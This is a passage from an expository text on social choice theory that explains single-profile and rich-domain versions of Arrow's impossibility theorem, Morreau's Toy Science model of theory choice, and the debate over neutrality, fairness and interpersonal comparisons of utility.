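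Now swap *a* and *b* in person 3's ranking, which becomes *bcda*. Majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so majority rule produces a cycle. No other method can avoid a dictator for this profile either, as long as it satisfies weak Pareto and nonnegative responsiveness:

1. Everyone prefers *b* to *d*, so *b* is above *d*.
2. Persons 1 and 2 prefer *a* to *b* and *a* to *d*, and person 3 disagrees both times. By neutrality, the overall ranking must treat these two disagreements alike. If *a* were tied with both *b* and *d*, then *b* and *d* would be tied too, which contradicts step 1. So either person 3 prevails alone on both pairs, or persons 1 and 2 prevail on both.
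3. If persons 1 and 2 prevail, *a* is above *b*. If *c* is level with *a* or higher, then *c* is above *b*, and person 2 has prevailed alone. If *c* is below *a*, person 1 has prevailed alone.

Someone therefore prevails even when the other two both disagree. Nonnegative responsiveness makes that person a dictator, since they can't face more opposition than this on any other pair.

Ordinary neutrality would not be enough to guarantee a dictator for this profile, because the overall ranking *acbd* satisfies neutrality and weak Pareto without one. That ranking puts *a* above *c*, as only person 1 wants, but puts *c* above *b*, although persons 1 and 3 both prefer *b*. Nonnegative responsiveness forbids this, because if person 1's preference prevails when no one else shares it, it must also prevail when person 3 does.

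The fourth alternative, *d*, also matters. Without it, only Condorcet's three rankings remain. Majority rule still produces a cycle, but treating all three alternatives as tied meets the other conditions, because there is no longer a pair that everyone ranks the same way.

Feldman and Serrano's second theorem generalises the argument to any number of people. Their condition, "complex diversity", concerns groups that are decisive for every pair. For every such group with two or more members, it requires three alternatives *x*, *y* and *z* such that:

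- some members of the group rank them *xyz*,
- the other members rank them *zxy*,
- everyone outside the group ranks them *yzx*.

The theorem is that any overall ordering that satisfies weak Pareto, nonnegative responsiveness and complex diversity has a dictator. By weak Pareto, the group of everyone is decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group. If it had two or more members, complex diversity would guarantee the three rankings that Arrow's proof uses to split a decisive group. As in that proof, one part of the group would then prevail against everyone else. Nonnegative responsiveness would make that part decisive for every pair, which is impossible because it is smaller than the smallest decisive group. So the smallest decisive group has one member, who is the dictator.

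The original three-person profile escapes the impossibility because it has no triple that splits persons 2 and 3. Of the pairs on which they agree, person 1 disagrees with them only by ranking *b* over *c*. Such a triple would require person 1 to rank a third alternative between *b* and *c*, but person 1's ranking, *abcd*, has none there.

Feldman and Serrano (2007), in another paper called *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, weaken the condition further by requiring the split only for decisive groups of the smallest size, which is all the proof uses. They call this "diversity under minimal decisiveness" and add a near-converse. If there is a dictator, the smallest decisive group has only one member, so the condition holds whatever the profile. This makes the condition almost necessary for the result, though in a rather trivial way.

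The weaker conditions are also harder to apply. Pollak's condition concerns only people's preferences, so we can check it before choosing an overall ranking. Feldman and Serrano's conditions depend on which groups are decisive, which depends on the overall ranking. So to show that a particular profile forces a dictator, we still have to consider every ranking that might avoid one, as in the example with *bcda*.

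### How many alternatives Pollak's condition needs

For *n* people there are 13 to the power *n* patterns, because each person can order the three placeholders in 13 ways. With *k* alternatives, there are *k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2) ways to choose one for *X*, another for *Y* and a third for *Z*. Each choice fits exactly one pattern. Pollak's condition therefore requires

> *k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2) ≥ 13ⁿ.

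Two people can have 169 preference patterns over three alternatives. Six alternatives give only 120 ordered triples and seven give 210, so two people need at least seven alternatives. Three people can have 2,197 patterns. Fourteen alternatives give 2,184 ordered triples, 13 too few, so three people need at least fifteen alternatives.

| People | Patterns | Fewest alternatives by this count |
|---|---|---|
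| 2 | 169 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 15 |
| 4 | 28,561 | 32 |
| 5 | 371,293 | 73 |
| 10 | about 138 billion | 5,167 |

Meeting these lower bounds does not guarantee that the condition holds. For example, seven alternatives are not enough for two people. In one of the 169 patterns, both people are indifferent among all three placeholders, so three of the alternatives must be tied for both. Swapping one of these three for another of them never produces a new pattern, so seven alternatives can produce at most 73 patterns, eight at most 136, and nine at most 229. Two people therefore need at least nine alternatives, though this argument does not show that nine are enough.

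Ties account for much of this. If nobody is ever indifferent, two people have only 36 patterns. Four alternatives are too few because they allow only 24 choices, but five are enough, as the rankings *abcde* and *daceb* show. Parks used a similar condition and, according to Feldman and Serrano, remarked that it requires at least 3 to the power *n* alternatives, or 27 for three people. Feldman and Serrano's own conditions are much less demanding, since the profile *abcd*, *cabd*, *bcda* forces a dictator for three people with only four alternatives.

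Ordinary elections cannot satisfy Pollak's condition. Ten candidates allow 720 ordered choices of three, which is too few even for three voters. With a hundred voters, the condition requires about 10³⁷ candidates. It is plausible only when there are extremely many alternatives, as in the problems about distributing goods that Bergson and Samuelson had in mind.

### Why divisible goods can supply the variety

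If people can divide goods as finely as they like, there are infinitely many alternatives, so the counting bound is met. But the alternatives also have to differ in the right ways. Suppose two selfish people share a single pie and leave nothing over. Whatever one person gains the other loses, so they never both prefer one division to another, and even simple diversity fails.

Neutrality still allows only three kinds of overall ranking here. Each person wants more pie, so the two disagree about every pair of divisions in the same way, and the overall ranking must always follow person 1, always follow person 2, or treat all the divisions as tied. Ranking divisions by their smallest slice met Arrow's conditions for this problem, but it violates neutrality. With ten pieces, it ranks an equal split above giving person 1 nine pieces, as person 2 prefers, but also above giving person 2 nine pieces,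 as person 1 prefers.

A second good can change this. Suppose two people share ten units of tea and ten of coffee, and each cares only about their own share. Person 1 values a unit of tea as much as two units of coffee, and person 2 values a unit of coffee as much as two units of tea. Consider three ways of sharing everything:

| Distribution | Person 1 receives | Person 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
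| *x* | all the tea | all the coffee |
| *y* | half of each | half of each |
| *z* | everything | nothing |

Both people prefer *x* to *y*, because each gets more of the drink they like better. Person 1 ranks the three *zxy* and person 2 ranks them *xyz*, as the two-person theorem requires. So any overall ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and neutrality has a dictator, whose strict preference prevails between any two ways of sharing the tea and coffee.

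Fleurbaey and Mongin give a geometric version of the two-person argument, simplified from a diagram by Samuelson. Each alternative is a point, with person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical axis. The argument starts from any point in the middle. By neutrality, all the alternatives below it and to its right, which are better for person 1 and worse for person 2, must compare with it in the same way. They cannot all be tied with it, because some of them are better for both people than others. So either they all rank above the starting point, and person 1 is a dictator, or they all rank below it, and person 2 is. Feldman and Serrano point out that this argument depends on an unstated assumption, simple diversity, because it needs two points in the same quadrant, one of them better for both people. Such pairs are easy to find when divisible goods make the points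 fill a region.

A single profile of selfish preferences over divisible goods can also satisfy Pollak's full condition, for any number of people. Suppose there are two goods, nobody's share limits anyone else's, and some goods may be left over. To fit a given pattern, we choose three distributions and give each person a large, medium or small bundle in each, according to that person's ranking of the placeholders. If someone is indifferent between two placeholders in the pattern, we give that person two different bundles of equal value. For person 1, the second bundle could have one unit less tea and two units more coffee than the first. Because people care only about their own bundles, we can choose each person's bundles separately. The profile therefore contains every pattern, even though selfishness excludes many profiles from the domain.

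## Morreau's rich domain condition

The variety in Arrow's theorem comes from different profiles of the same alternatives, while in Pollak's it comes from different alternatives within one profile. The philosopher Michael Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, proposed a condition that lets a domain draw on both sources. He was studying how scientists compare theories by several criteria, such as fit with the data and simplicity. Each criterion ranks the theories much as a voter ranks candidates.

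### Patterns and richness

Like Pollak's condition, Morreau's uses patterns of placeholders, with one ordering for each person or criterion. A profile realizes a pattern if we can put a different alternative in place of each placeholder so that every person or criterion ranks the alternatives just as the pattern ranks the placeholders. The condition is:

> A domain is rich if, for every pattern of three placeholders, some profile in the domain realizes it.

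Both the profile and the three alternatives may change from one pattern to the next.

In a simple case, there are two people, three alternatives and no ties. Person 1 always has the ranking *abc*, while person 2 may have any of the six rankings. This domain has only six of the 36 possible profiles, yet it realizes all 36 patterns. For example, one pattern has person 1 ranking the placeholders *ZXY* and person 2 ranking them *XYZ*. Since person 1 has *abc*, we use *a* for *Z*, *b* for *X* and *c* for *Y*. Person 2 then needs the ranking *bca*, which the domain allows.

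Since we can relabel the placeholders, we don't have to check every pattern separately. If there are no ties, Feldman and Serrano put the number to check at 6^(*n* − 1) for *n* people.

To cover ties as well, person 1 needs a longer ordering. Suppose it puts *a* first, then *b*, *c* and *d* tied, then *e* last. Person 2 may rank the five alternatives in any way. Person 1's ordering contains every kind of triple: *a*, *b*, *e* with no ties; *a*, *b*, *c* with a tie at the bottom; *b*, *c*, *e* with a tie at the top; and *b*, *c*, *d* all tied. The domain is therefore rich, although person 1's ordering never changes and the domain has only 541 of the 292,681 possible profiles.

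### The theorem and its proof

Morreau's theorem uses neutrality in its general form, which applies between profiles as well as within them. The theorem is:

> If the number of criteria is finite, no aggregation rule that has a rich domain and always produces an ordering can satisfy neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together.

The proof adapts one of John Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem. Like the proof in which *b* moves to the top of one person's ranking at a time, it looks for the point at which the overall result changes. Here is the argument for three criteria. It starts with four patterns for two placeholders, *S* and *T*:

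| Pattern | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *T* above *S* | *T* above *S* | *T* above *S* |
| 1 | *S* above *T* | *T* above *S* | *T* above *S* |
| 2 | *S* above *T* | *S* above *T* | *T* above *S* |
| 3 | *S* above *T* | *S* above *T* | *S* above *T* |

Because the domain is rich, each pattern fits some pair of alternatives in some profile. (Richness concerns three placeholders, but we can add a third one anywhere and ignore it.) By neutrality, all pairs that fit the same pattern get the same overall result. Weak Pareto puts *T* above *S* in pattern 0 and *S* above *T* in pattern 3, so as we go down the table we must reach a first pattern in which *T* is no longer strictly above *S* overall. The criterion that switches sides at that pattern is the pivotal criterion.

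Suppose it is criterion 2. Then *T* is above *S* in pattern 1, and *S* is at least as high as *T* in pattern 2. To show that criterion 2 is a dictator, take any profile in the domain and any alternatives *p* and *q* that criterion 2 ranks in that order. Now consider this pattern with a third placeholder:

- Criterion 1 ranks *Z* above both *X* and *Y*.
- Criterion 2 ranks them *XZY*.
- Criterion 3 ranks *Z* below both *X* and *Y*.

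Criteria 1 and 3 rank *X* against *Y* in whatever way they rank *p* against *q*. By richness, some alternatives *x*, *y* and *z* fit this pattern in some profile. The rest takes four steps:

1. Criteria 1 and 2 prefer *z* to *y*, and criterion 3 prefers *y* to *z*. This is pattern 2, with *z* as *S* and *y* as *T*, so *z* is at least as high as *y*.
2. Criterion 1 prefers *z* to *x*, and criteria 2 and 3 prefer *x* to *z*. This is pattern 1, with *z* as *S* and *x* as *T*, so *x* is above *z*.
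3. The overall ranking is transitive, so *x* is above *y*.
4. Every criterion ranks *p* against *q* as it ranks *x* against *y*, so by neutrality *p* is above *q*.

The overall ranking therefore follows criterion 2 whenever that criterion ranks one option strictly above another. With any other number of criteria, the ones before the pivotal criterion rank *Z* above both *X* and *Y*, and the ones after it rank *Z* below both. The number must be finite so that switching the criteria one by one eventually makes all of them favor *S*.

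The proof uses only 6 of the 169 patterns that richness provides for two criteria, and 27 of the 2,197 for three. These counts arise because, for each criterion that might be pivotal, every other criterion can rank *X* against *Y* in three ways. Richness is therefore a stronger condition than the theorem requires.

### Toy Science

Theory choice often has too little variety for a free triple. Morreau built a small model, Toy Science, to see whether theory choice could still have a rich domain. In the model, possible worlds are complete ways things might be. A theory is the finite set of worlds compatible with it, so the theory {*u*, *v*} is true if the actual world is *u* or *v*. A body of data is also a finite set of worlds. The worlds are points in space, and the distance *d* between two of them measures how much they differ.

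A theory *T* fits the data *D* better the closer it comes to them. The measure is the shortest distance between a world in *T* and a world in *D*:

> in(*T*, *D*) = min { *d*(*v*, *w*) : *v* in *T*, *w* in *D* }

If the theory and the data have a world in common, this distance is zero and the fit is perfect.

For simplicity, each world *w* has a degree of complexity *c*(*w*), and a theory is as complex as the least complex world it allows:

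> *c*(*T*) = min { *c*(*w*) : *w* in *T* }

Suppose a world with both matter and immaterial souls is more complex than a world with matter alone. Then a theory on which souls exist is less simple than one that leaves open whether they exist.

Which of two theories is simpler depends only on which worlds each contains, so new data can change how well theories fit but not how they rank in simplicity. The simplicity ordering of any set of theories is therefore the same in every profile. Three theories form a free triple only if simplicity ranks them in all 13 possible ways across profiles, so Toy Science has no free triples.

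The possible rankings by fit can be restricted too. The theory {*u*, *v*} contains every world in {*u*}, so its shortest distance to the data is never longer than {*u*}'s, and {*u*} cannot fit better whatever the data are.

Morreau's first example has seven theories, one for each non-empty set of the worlds *u*, *v* and *w*. The data can be any non-empty set of nine worlds, so there are 511 possible data sets and at most 511 profiles. Seven theories can be weakly ordered in 47,293 ways, so an unrestricted domain for two criteria would have 2,236,627,849 profiles. Nearly all of these profiles would include a simplicity ordering that is wrong for the theories, and Morreau considers it absurd to require a rule to accept them.

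### Twelve theories and 52 data sets

The domain can still be rich, because simplicity can rank one set of three theories differently from another. Morreau's second example uses equilateral triangles of worlds, each with *u*, *v* and *w* at its corners and two more worlds on each side. The world *uv* lies between *u* and *v* but nearer to *u*, *vu* lies nearer to *v*, and so on. If the sides are four units long and *uv* is one unit from *u*, then *uv* is three units from *v* and about 3.6 from *w*. When the data consist of *uv* alone, the theory {*u*} fits best, {*v*} second and {*w*} last.

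Thirteen data sets from one triangle produce all 13 orderings of its three corner theories:

| Example of the data | Ordering by fit | Data sets of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| {*u*, *v*, *w*} | all three tied | 1 |
| {*u*, *v*} | {*u*} and {*v*} tied, then {*w*} | 3 |
| {*u*} | {*u*}, then {*v*} and {*w*} tied | 3 |
| {*uv*} | {*u*}, {*v*}, {*w*} | 6 |

The example has four such triangles, which differ in how complex their corners are. The numbers in this table are one way to meet Morreau's requirements:

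| Triangle | Complexity of *u*, *v*, *w* | Ordering by simplicity | Patterns realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | all three tied | 13 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | {*u*} and {*v*} tied, then {*w*} | 39 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | {*u*}, then {*v*} and {*w*} tied | 39 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | {*u*}, {*v*}, {*w*} | 78 |

Each of the twelve corners is a theory by itself, and each of the four triangles has 13 data sets, which makes 52 data sets in total. To realize a pattern, we first choose the triangle whose simplicity ordering has the right shape, then assign its corners to the placeholders, and then choose the data. Suppose the pattern is *XYZ* by fit and *ZXY* by simplicity. The simplicity ordering has no ties, so we use triangle 4, with {*u*} for *Z*, {*v*} for *X* and {*w*} for *Y*. The fit ordering then has to be {*v*}, {*w*}, {*u*}, and the data set {*vw*} produces it.

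The last column of the table adds up to 169, the total number of patterns for two criteria, so the domain is rich. It has at most 52 profiles. Twelve theories can be weakly ordered in 28,091,567,595 ways, so an unrestricted domain for two criteria would contain the square of that number, about 7.9 × 10²⁰ profiles.

By Morreau's theorem, any rule for this domain that satisfies neutrality and weak Pareto has either fit or simplicity as its dictator. Ranking the theories by fit and using simplicity only to break ties is one such rule. A compromise would have to favour the better fit in some disagreements and the simpler theory in others. But orderings do not record how much better one theory fits or how much simpler another is, so with two criteria all such disagreements look the same, and neutrality requires the rule to settle them the same way.

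The theorem needs even fewer than 52 profiles. The proof's six patterns for two criteria all occur with the six theories of triangles 2 and 4 and five data sets: {*uw*}, {*vw*}, {*vu*} and {*v*} in triangle 4, and {*uw*} in triangle 2.

### How richness compares with the other conditions

The less a domain condition requires the same alternatives to change places, the more an impossibility theorem has to assume about how a rule treats different alternatives:

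| Domain condition | Where the variety lies | Consistency condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | People rank the same alternatives in every possible way, in different profiles | Independence |
| Free triples, for every three alternatives or in connected chains | People rank the same three alternatives in every possible way, in different profiles | Independence |
| Pollak's condition | Different triples of alternatives fit different patterns, all in one profile | Neutrality within that profile |
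| Richness | Different triples may fit different patterns, in the same profile or in different ones | Neutrality within and between profiles |

Each of the first three conditions implies richness when there are at least three alternatives. A single free triple is enough, because its three alternatives fit each pattern in at least one profile. The earlier domain with two blocks, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*}, is therefore rich. On that domain, Arrow's conditions allow a rule that follows person 1 in the first block and person 2 in the second. This rule violates neutrality, because person 1 wins a disagreement about *a* and *b* but loses the same kind of disagreement about *d* and *e*.

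A profile that satisfies Pollak's condition realizes every pattern on its own, so a domain that contains only this profile is rich. On such a domain, general neutrality is the same as single-profile neutrality. Morreau's theorem then implies that if a fixed profile is sufficiently diverse, weak Pareto and neutrality together require a dictator. He presents his theorem as a variant of the single-profile theorems of Parks and of Kemp and Ng, for cases where profiles vary, but much less than Arrow assumed.

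For three people, the single-peaked domain is not rich, because no three alternatives in it can fit the pattern of Condorcet's three rankings. If the domain were rich, the theorem would contradict Black's, since majority rule is neutral.

### Why independence is not enough

Richness does not force a dictator if we replace neutrality with independence. The clearest case is a domain with one profile, where independence holds trivially. For example, the profile could consist of the rankings *abcde* and *daceb*, which together realize every pattern without ties. The Borda count gives *a* nine points, *d* seven, *c* six, *b* five and *e* three, so the overall ranking is *adcbe*. This respects all five preferences that the two people share. Neither person is a dictator, because the overall ranking puts *d* above *c* although person 1 prefers *c*, and *a* above *d* although person 2 prefers *d*.

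Independence can also be too weak when a rich domain has many profiles. In the domain where person 1 always has *abc* and person 2 may have any ranking, a rule can always put *a* first and then rank *b* and *c* as person 2 does. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions:

- It always produces an ordering.
- It satisfies weak Pareto, because person 1 never prefers anything to *a*, and if both people prefer *b* to *c*, so does person 2.
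- It satisfies independence, because the ranking of *b* and *c* depends only on how person 2 ranks those two, and *a* is above both in every profile.
- Neither person is a dictator. Person 2 loses when preferring *b* to *a*, and person 1 loses when person 2 prefers *c* to *b*.

The same idea works for the twelve theories. A rule can rank {*u*} from triangle 1 first whatever the data, since no theory is simpler, and rank the other eleven by fit. Among those eleven, the rule sometimes ranks a better-fitting theory above a simpler one. It also ranks {*u*} above any theory that fits better.

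The philosopher Samir Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, asked whether Arrow's other conditions are compatible on a domain of this kind, with one fixed simplicity ordering and every possible ordering by accuracy. He reports that John Weymark found an example showing that they are compatible when neither criterion has ties. Weymark also proved that any three theories then include a pair for which one criterion always determines the ranking. Under the rule that puts *a* first, for example, person 1 decides both pairs that include *a*, and person 2 decides the other. Such a rule has no dictator, but it never weighs one ranking against the other.

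Morreau's proof breaks down here because it moves results from one pair of alternatives to another. Independence only allows a result for a pair to move to the same pair in another profile. With a free triple, the profiles supply enough combinations for those three alternatives. In a rich domain, the next combination the proof needs may occur only for other alternatives, and independence does not determine how a rule must rank those.

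### Alternatives as labels

Some people think Arrow's theorem already covers cases like Toy Science because its alternatives are only labels, which can stand for different things on different occasions. Morreau calls this reading part of the folklore of the subject. An anonymous reviewer of another of his papers insisted that we "must" read the alternatives this way. Morreau suggests that people may do so because they think of a rule as a procedure used repeatedly, like a voting method applied to a new slate of candidates each year.

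Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson consider the idea in *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism* (2006). They defend using a single profile by arguing that if each alternative is a complete history of the world, the alternatives already determine everyone's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they quickly set aside the reading in terms of labels, and nobody seems to have developed it since.

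The reading changes two of Arrow's conditions. Suppose a club elects a president every year from three candidates, listed on the ballot as *X*, *Y* and *Z*. On the standard reading, unrestricted domain requires that the members could rank this year's three candidates in any combination of ways. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are labels, it requires only that, for each combination of rankings, there are three possible candidates whom the members would rank that way. This weaker condition amounts to richness.

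Independence, by contrast, becomes stronger. If every member ranks *X* against *Y* exactly as they did last year, the overall ranking of *X* and *Y* must also be the same, even though *X* and *Y* are now different people. On the standard reading, independence never compares one pair of candidates with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes give this as an example of how labels cause confusion by blurring the distinction between independence and neutrality.

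Morreau accepts that people may interpret a theorem's symbols as they like, but he thinks it better to leave Arrow's framework alone and use separate notions of richness and neutrality. Okasha agrees that treating the alternatives as labels is likely to cause confusion. One danger is that someone will defend unrestricted domain on one reading and independence on the other. In Toy Science, three labels can have any of the 169 profiles, because the twelve theories realize every pattern. The rule that always puts {*u*} from triangle 1 first satisfies independence in the standard sense. This rule has no dictator, though combining the two readings could suggest that Arrow's theorem gives it one. The rule does not assign a fixed result to each profile of labels, because the result depends on whether one of the labels stands for the favoured theory.

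## Whether neutrality and non-dictatorship are fair demands

The theorems for single profiles and rich domains need far fewer profiles than Arrow's, but they assume neutrality, which Arrow did not. Their importance depends on whether a rule should be neutral and whether anything is wrong with having a dictator in Arrow's technical sense.

### Samuelson's chocolates

In 1977, Samuelson argued against neutrality with an example in which two people divide 100 chocolates, and each is hungry enough to eat them all. Suppose person 1 has all 100. Many people would think it an improvement to give person 2 one chocolate, which changes the division from (100, 0) to (99, 1). Person 1 prefers the first division and person 2 prefers the second, so ranking (99, 1) higher overall means following person 2's preference.

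Every further transfer from person 1 to person 2 produces the same disagreement, and neutrality requires the overall ranking to favor person 2 each time. So (98, 2) is better than (99, 1), and (0, 100) is better than any other division, including an equal split. Anyone who wants person 2 to have one chocolate has to want person 2 to have all of them. Samuelson wrote that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

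Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that the economist David Mayston had published the same objection in 1974, with more at stake. He compared three situations:

| Situation | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | starving | well fed, with £1 more than in *b* |
| *b* | well fed | well fed |
| *c* | well fed, with £1 more than in *b* | starving |

Suppose person 1 ranks three distributions of money *cba*, from best to worst, and person 2 ranks them *abc*. Surely *b* is better than *c*, because it saves person 2 from starving and costs person 1 only £1. But if the overall ranking follows person 2's preference here, neutrality requires it to do the same for *a* and *b*. It must then put *a* above *b*, which implies that person 1 should starve so that person 2 can have another £1.

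### What neutrality excludes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about two people, Peter and Paul. In one case Peter is very rich, Paul is desperately poor, and someone proposes moving a little of Peter's wealth to Paul. In the other case Paul is the rich one, and the proposal is still to take from Peter and give to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so a neutral rule has to approve both transfers or neither.

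Amartya Sen called the underlying view welfarism: the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how much utility each person has in it. Arrow's framework contains no information about utility except preference orderings, so there welfarism means that only preferences count. The distribution of wealth, people's rights and their reasons for wanting things matter only if they affect somebody's preferences. Weak Pareto applies the same idea to cases where everyone agrees, and Sen argued that even this could be too strong a requirement. He proved in 1970 that, on an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto conflicts with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail.

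Independence lets a rule consider these other facts. It doesn't require the rule to treat the two cases alike, so the rule can approve of taking from the rich and disapprove of taking from the poor.

However, independence leaves much less room for other facts when the domain is unrestricted. Suppose a rule gives Paul his way in the first case because Peter is rich. By Arrow's proof, a person who prevails against everyone else on one pair is decisive for every pair, so Paul also gets his way in the second case. Facts about wealth can then matter only where Paul is indifferent. Sen therefore thought that anyone who objects to neutrality in the single-profile theorems should also question Arrow's theorem.

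### Ties and counting rules

Feldman and Serrano think the chocolates are a vivid attack on neutrality but not a compelling reason to drop it. One of their replies is that society need not prefer (99, 1) to (100, 0). If society ranks the two equally, neutrality makes all the divisions equally good, and nobody has to get the whole box.

This is consistent, but it means giving up every judgement about how to divide the chocolates. In Mayston's example, saving person 2 from starvation would be no better than letting person 1 keep £1. A tie is also not always possible. When two people share tea and coffee and value them differently, strong Pareto and neutrality force the overall ranking to follow one person's preferences over the other's.

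Feldman and Serrano also reply that majority voting is neutral, as is any other procedure that counts who prefers what without weighing how strongly they feel. They argue that we cannot lightly dismiss a condition that such widely used procedures satisfy.

Neutrality is a reasonable demand in elections, but majority voting is a poor way to divide a box of chocolates. If three selfish people vote on how to share it, (0, 50, 50) beats (34, 33, 33) by two votes to one. The majority can take everything from the other person, and a neutral rule must treat this vote like any other that the same two people win.

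Neutrality is doubtful even for some kinds of voting. Fleurbaey and Mongin report Pollak's example of a jury. If a group of jurors can elect Smith foreman over the opposition of the rest, neutrality implies that the same group can convict the defendant over the opposition of the rest.

### Neutrality among similar cases

Morreau takes a position between these two. He notes that a society might have reason to let a simple majority overturn the status quo in ordinary matters but require a larger majority in extraordinary ones, which violates neutrality. Similarly, he sees no reason why simplicity and fit with the data should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. But within one scientific field, or among routine votes, we might expect people to settle similar disagreements in the same way. Neutrality restricted to sufficiently similar cases seems to him part of what makes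 a procedure principled.

This seems right, and it limits the theorems. Morreau's proof uses neutrality to carry a result from one set of alternatives to another. If neutrality applies only within ecology and within physics, one of those fields has to supply all the necessary patterns by itself, rather than the two supplying them together.

The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. If every pair of alternatives counts as a special case, neutrality requires nothing within a single profile, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the only relevant similarity is in people's preferences, the problem in the chocolate example returns. Someone who wants to avoid the theorem therefore has to name a relevant difference, such as whether Peter is rich or poor.

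### Whether orderings commit us to neutrality

Kemp and Ng, and Parks, concluded from their theorems that we must either accept a dictator or compare different people's utilities. That conclusion assumes we have to keep neutrality.

Fleurbaey and Mongin trace how Kemp and Ng's defence of neutrality changed. In 1976 they presented their conditions as reasonable. In 1977, after Samuelson's chocolate example, they said they weren't claiming neutrality was reasonable or unreasonable, only that it expressed the requirement "that only individual orderings count". In 1982 they offered a proof of this that assumed a form of independence, which they called extremely reasonable. They could not derive that assumption from the requirement about orderings, so they were again relying on a condition their opponents could reject. Parks had been more careful and said from the start that he was not arguing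 for or against neutrality.

Mayston had an example in which orderings alone give a reason to violate neutrality:

- Person 1: *xzwy*
- Person 2: *wyxz*

Suppose the overall ranking treats *x* and *y* as tied. Person 1 prefers *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, and person 2 disagrees both times, so neutrality requires *z* and *w* to be tied too. But both people prefer *x* to *z* and *w* to *y*, so *w* must rank above *z*, not tied with it.

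Mayston found nothing wrong with this result. Person 1 ranks both *z* and *w* between *x* and *y*, so the gap between *z* and *w* is smaller than the gap between *x* and *y*. Person 2 ranks both *x* and *y* between *w* and *z*, so for person 2 the gap between *z* and *w* is larger. If the disagreement about *x* and *y* is evenly balanced, there is a case for siding with person 2 about *z* and *w*. All of this information comes from the two orderings, so we can reject neutrality using only orderings.

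### Comparing indifference curves

Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that we can compare people's positions without comparing their utilities. Their method uses indifference curves, each made up of all the bundles of goods that one person likes equally well. In the earlier example, there are ten units of tea and ten of coffee. Person 1 values a unit of tea as much as two units of coffee, and person 2 values a unit of coffee as much as two units of tea. For each person, we find the fraction of the whole supply that they like exactly as much as their own bundle.

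Person 1, for instance, is indifferent between having all the tea and having two thirds of everything. Two thirds of everything contains 3⅓ fewer units of tea and 6⅔ more units of coffee, and for person 1 these balance. We then rank distributions by the smaller of the two people's fractions:

| Distribution | Person 1's fraction | Person 2's fraction | Smaller fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tea to person 1, all the coffee to person 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
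| Half of each to both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything to person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything to person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This rule always produces an ordering. It satisfies weak Pareto, because if both people prefer one distribution to another, both of their fractions are larger in it. Neither person is a dictator, because an even split ranks above giving everything to person 1 and above giving everything to person 2. Those two rankings together violate neutrality. The fractions depend only on which bundles each person finds equally good, so the rule doesn't require knowing how much satisfaction anyone gets from tea.

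The idea comes from work on fairness by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978, and Samuelson had sketched something similar in his reply to Kemp and Ng. It still requires the ethical judgement that two people with equal fractions are equally well placed. Bergson called such a judgement a "rule of equity", and he had at first compared people's wealth at fixed prices. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that the Bergson–Samuelson function was useless for policy decisions as long as nobody specified its form, but they think theories of fairness can now be used to specify it.

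Over many profiles, rules of this kind also violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example from Fleurbaey. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Someone proposes to take one apple and one orange from Bob and give them to Ann:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 3 apples, 11 oranges |
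| After | 11 apples, 3 oranges | 2 apples, 10 oranges |

Ann and Bob both want more fruit, so Ann always favours the transfer and Bob always opposes it. In one profile, each likes the two "before" baskets equally well, so neither envies the other before the transfer, but Bob envies Ann after it. In another profile, each likes the two "after" baskets equally well, so Ann envies Bob before the transfer, but neither envies the other after it. A rule meant to avoid envy should reject the transfer in the first profile and accept it in the second. Independence forbids this, because each person's preference about the transfer is the same in both profiles.

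Fleurbaey therefore recommends a weaker condition, which lets the ranking of two alternatives also depend on which other alternatives each person finds exactly as good as either of them. Arrow came to have some sympathy with this idea. He wrote in 1967 that independence was stricter than desirable, and that preferences over "irrelevant" alternatives might permit meaningful comparisons between people. In 1983 he agreed that there are Bergson–Samuelson functions without a dictator.

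### Sen's richer inputs

The other way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use richer information by comparing utilities between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that this is the most promising approach. Sen showed in 1970 how to study it. In his version of Arrow's framework, each person assigns a number to every alternative instead of just ranking the alternatives. Two profiles of numbers that differ only in meaningless ways must produce the same overall ranking. Which rules are possible then depends on which differences are considered meaningful.

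Here is an example with two people and two alternatives:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| *y* | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

We learn from the orderings only that person 1 prefers *x* and person 2 prefers *y*. With the numbers, we can make at least two further arguments. A utilitarian adds up the numbers and chooses *x*, because person 1 gains four and person 2 loses only two. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle gives priority to the worst off, chooses *y*, because person 2 is worst off either way and does better under *y*.

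Both arguments require comparisons between people. Suppose that each person's numbers measure the strength of that person's preferences, but that the two scales are unrelated. We can then multiply person 2's numbers by ten without changing their meaning:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 9 | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| *y* | 5 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Now the sum favours *y* and the smaller number favours *x*, so neither method has a definite answer.

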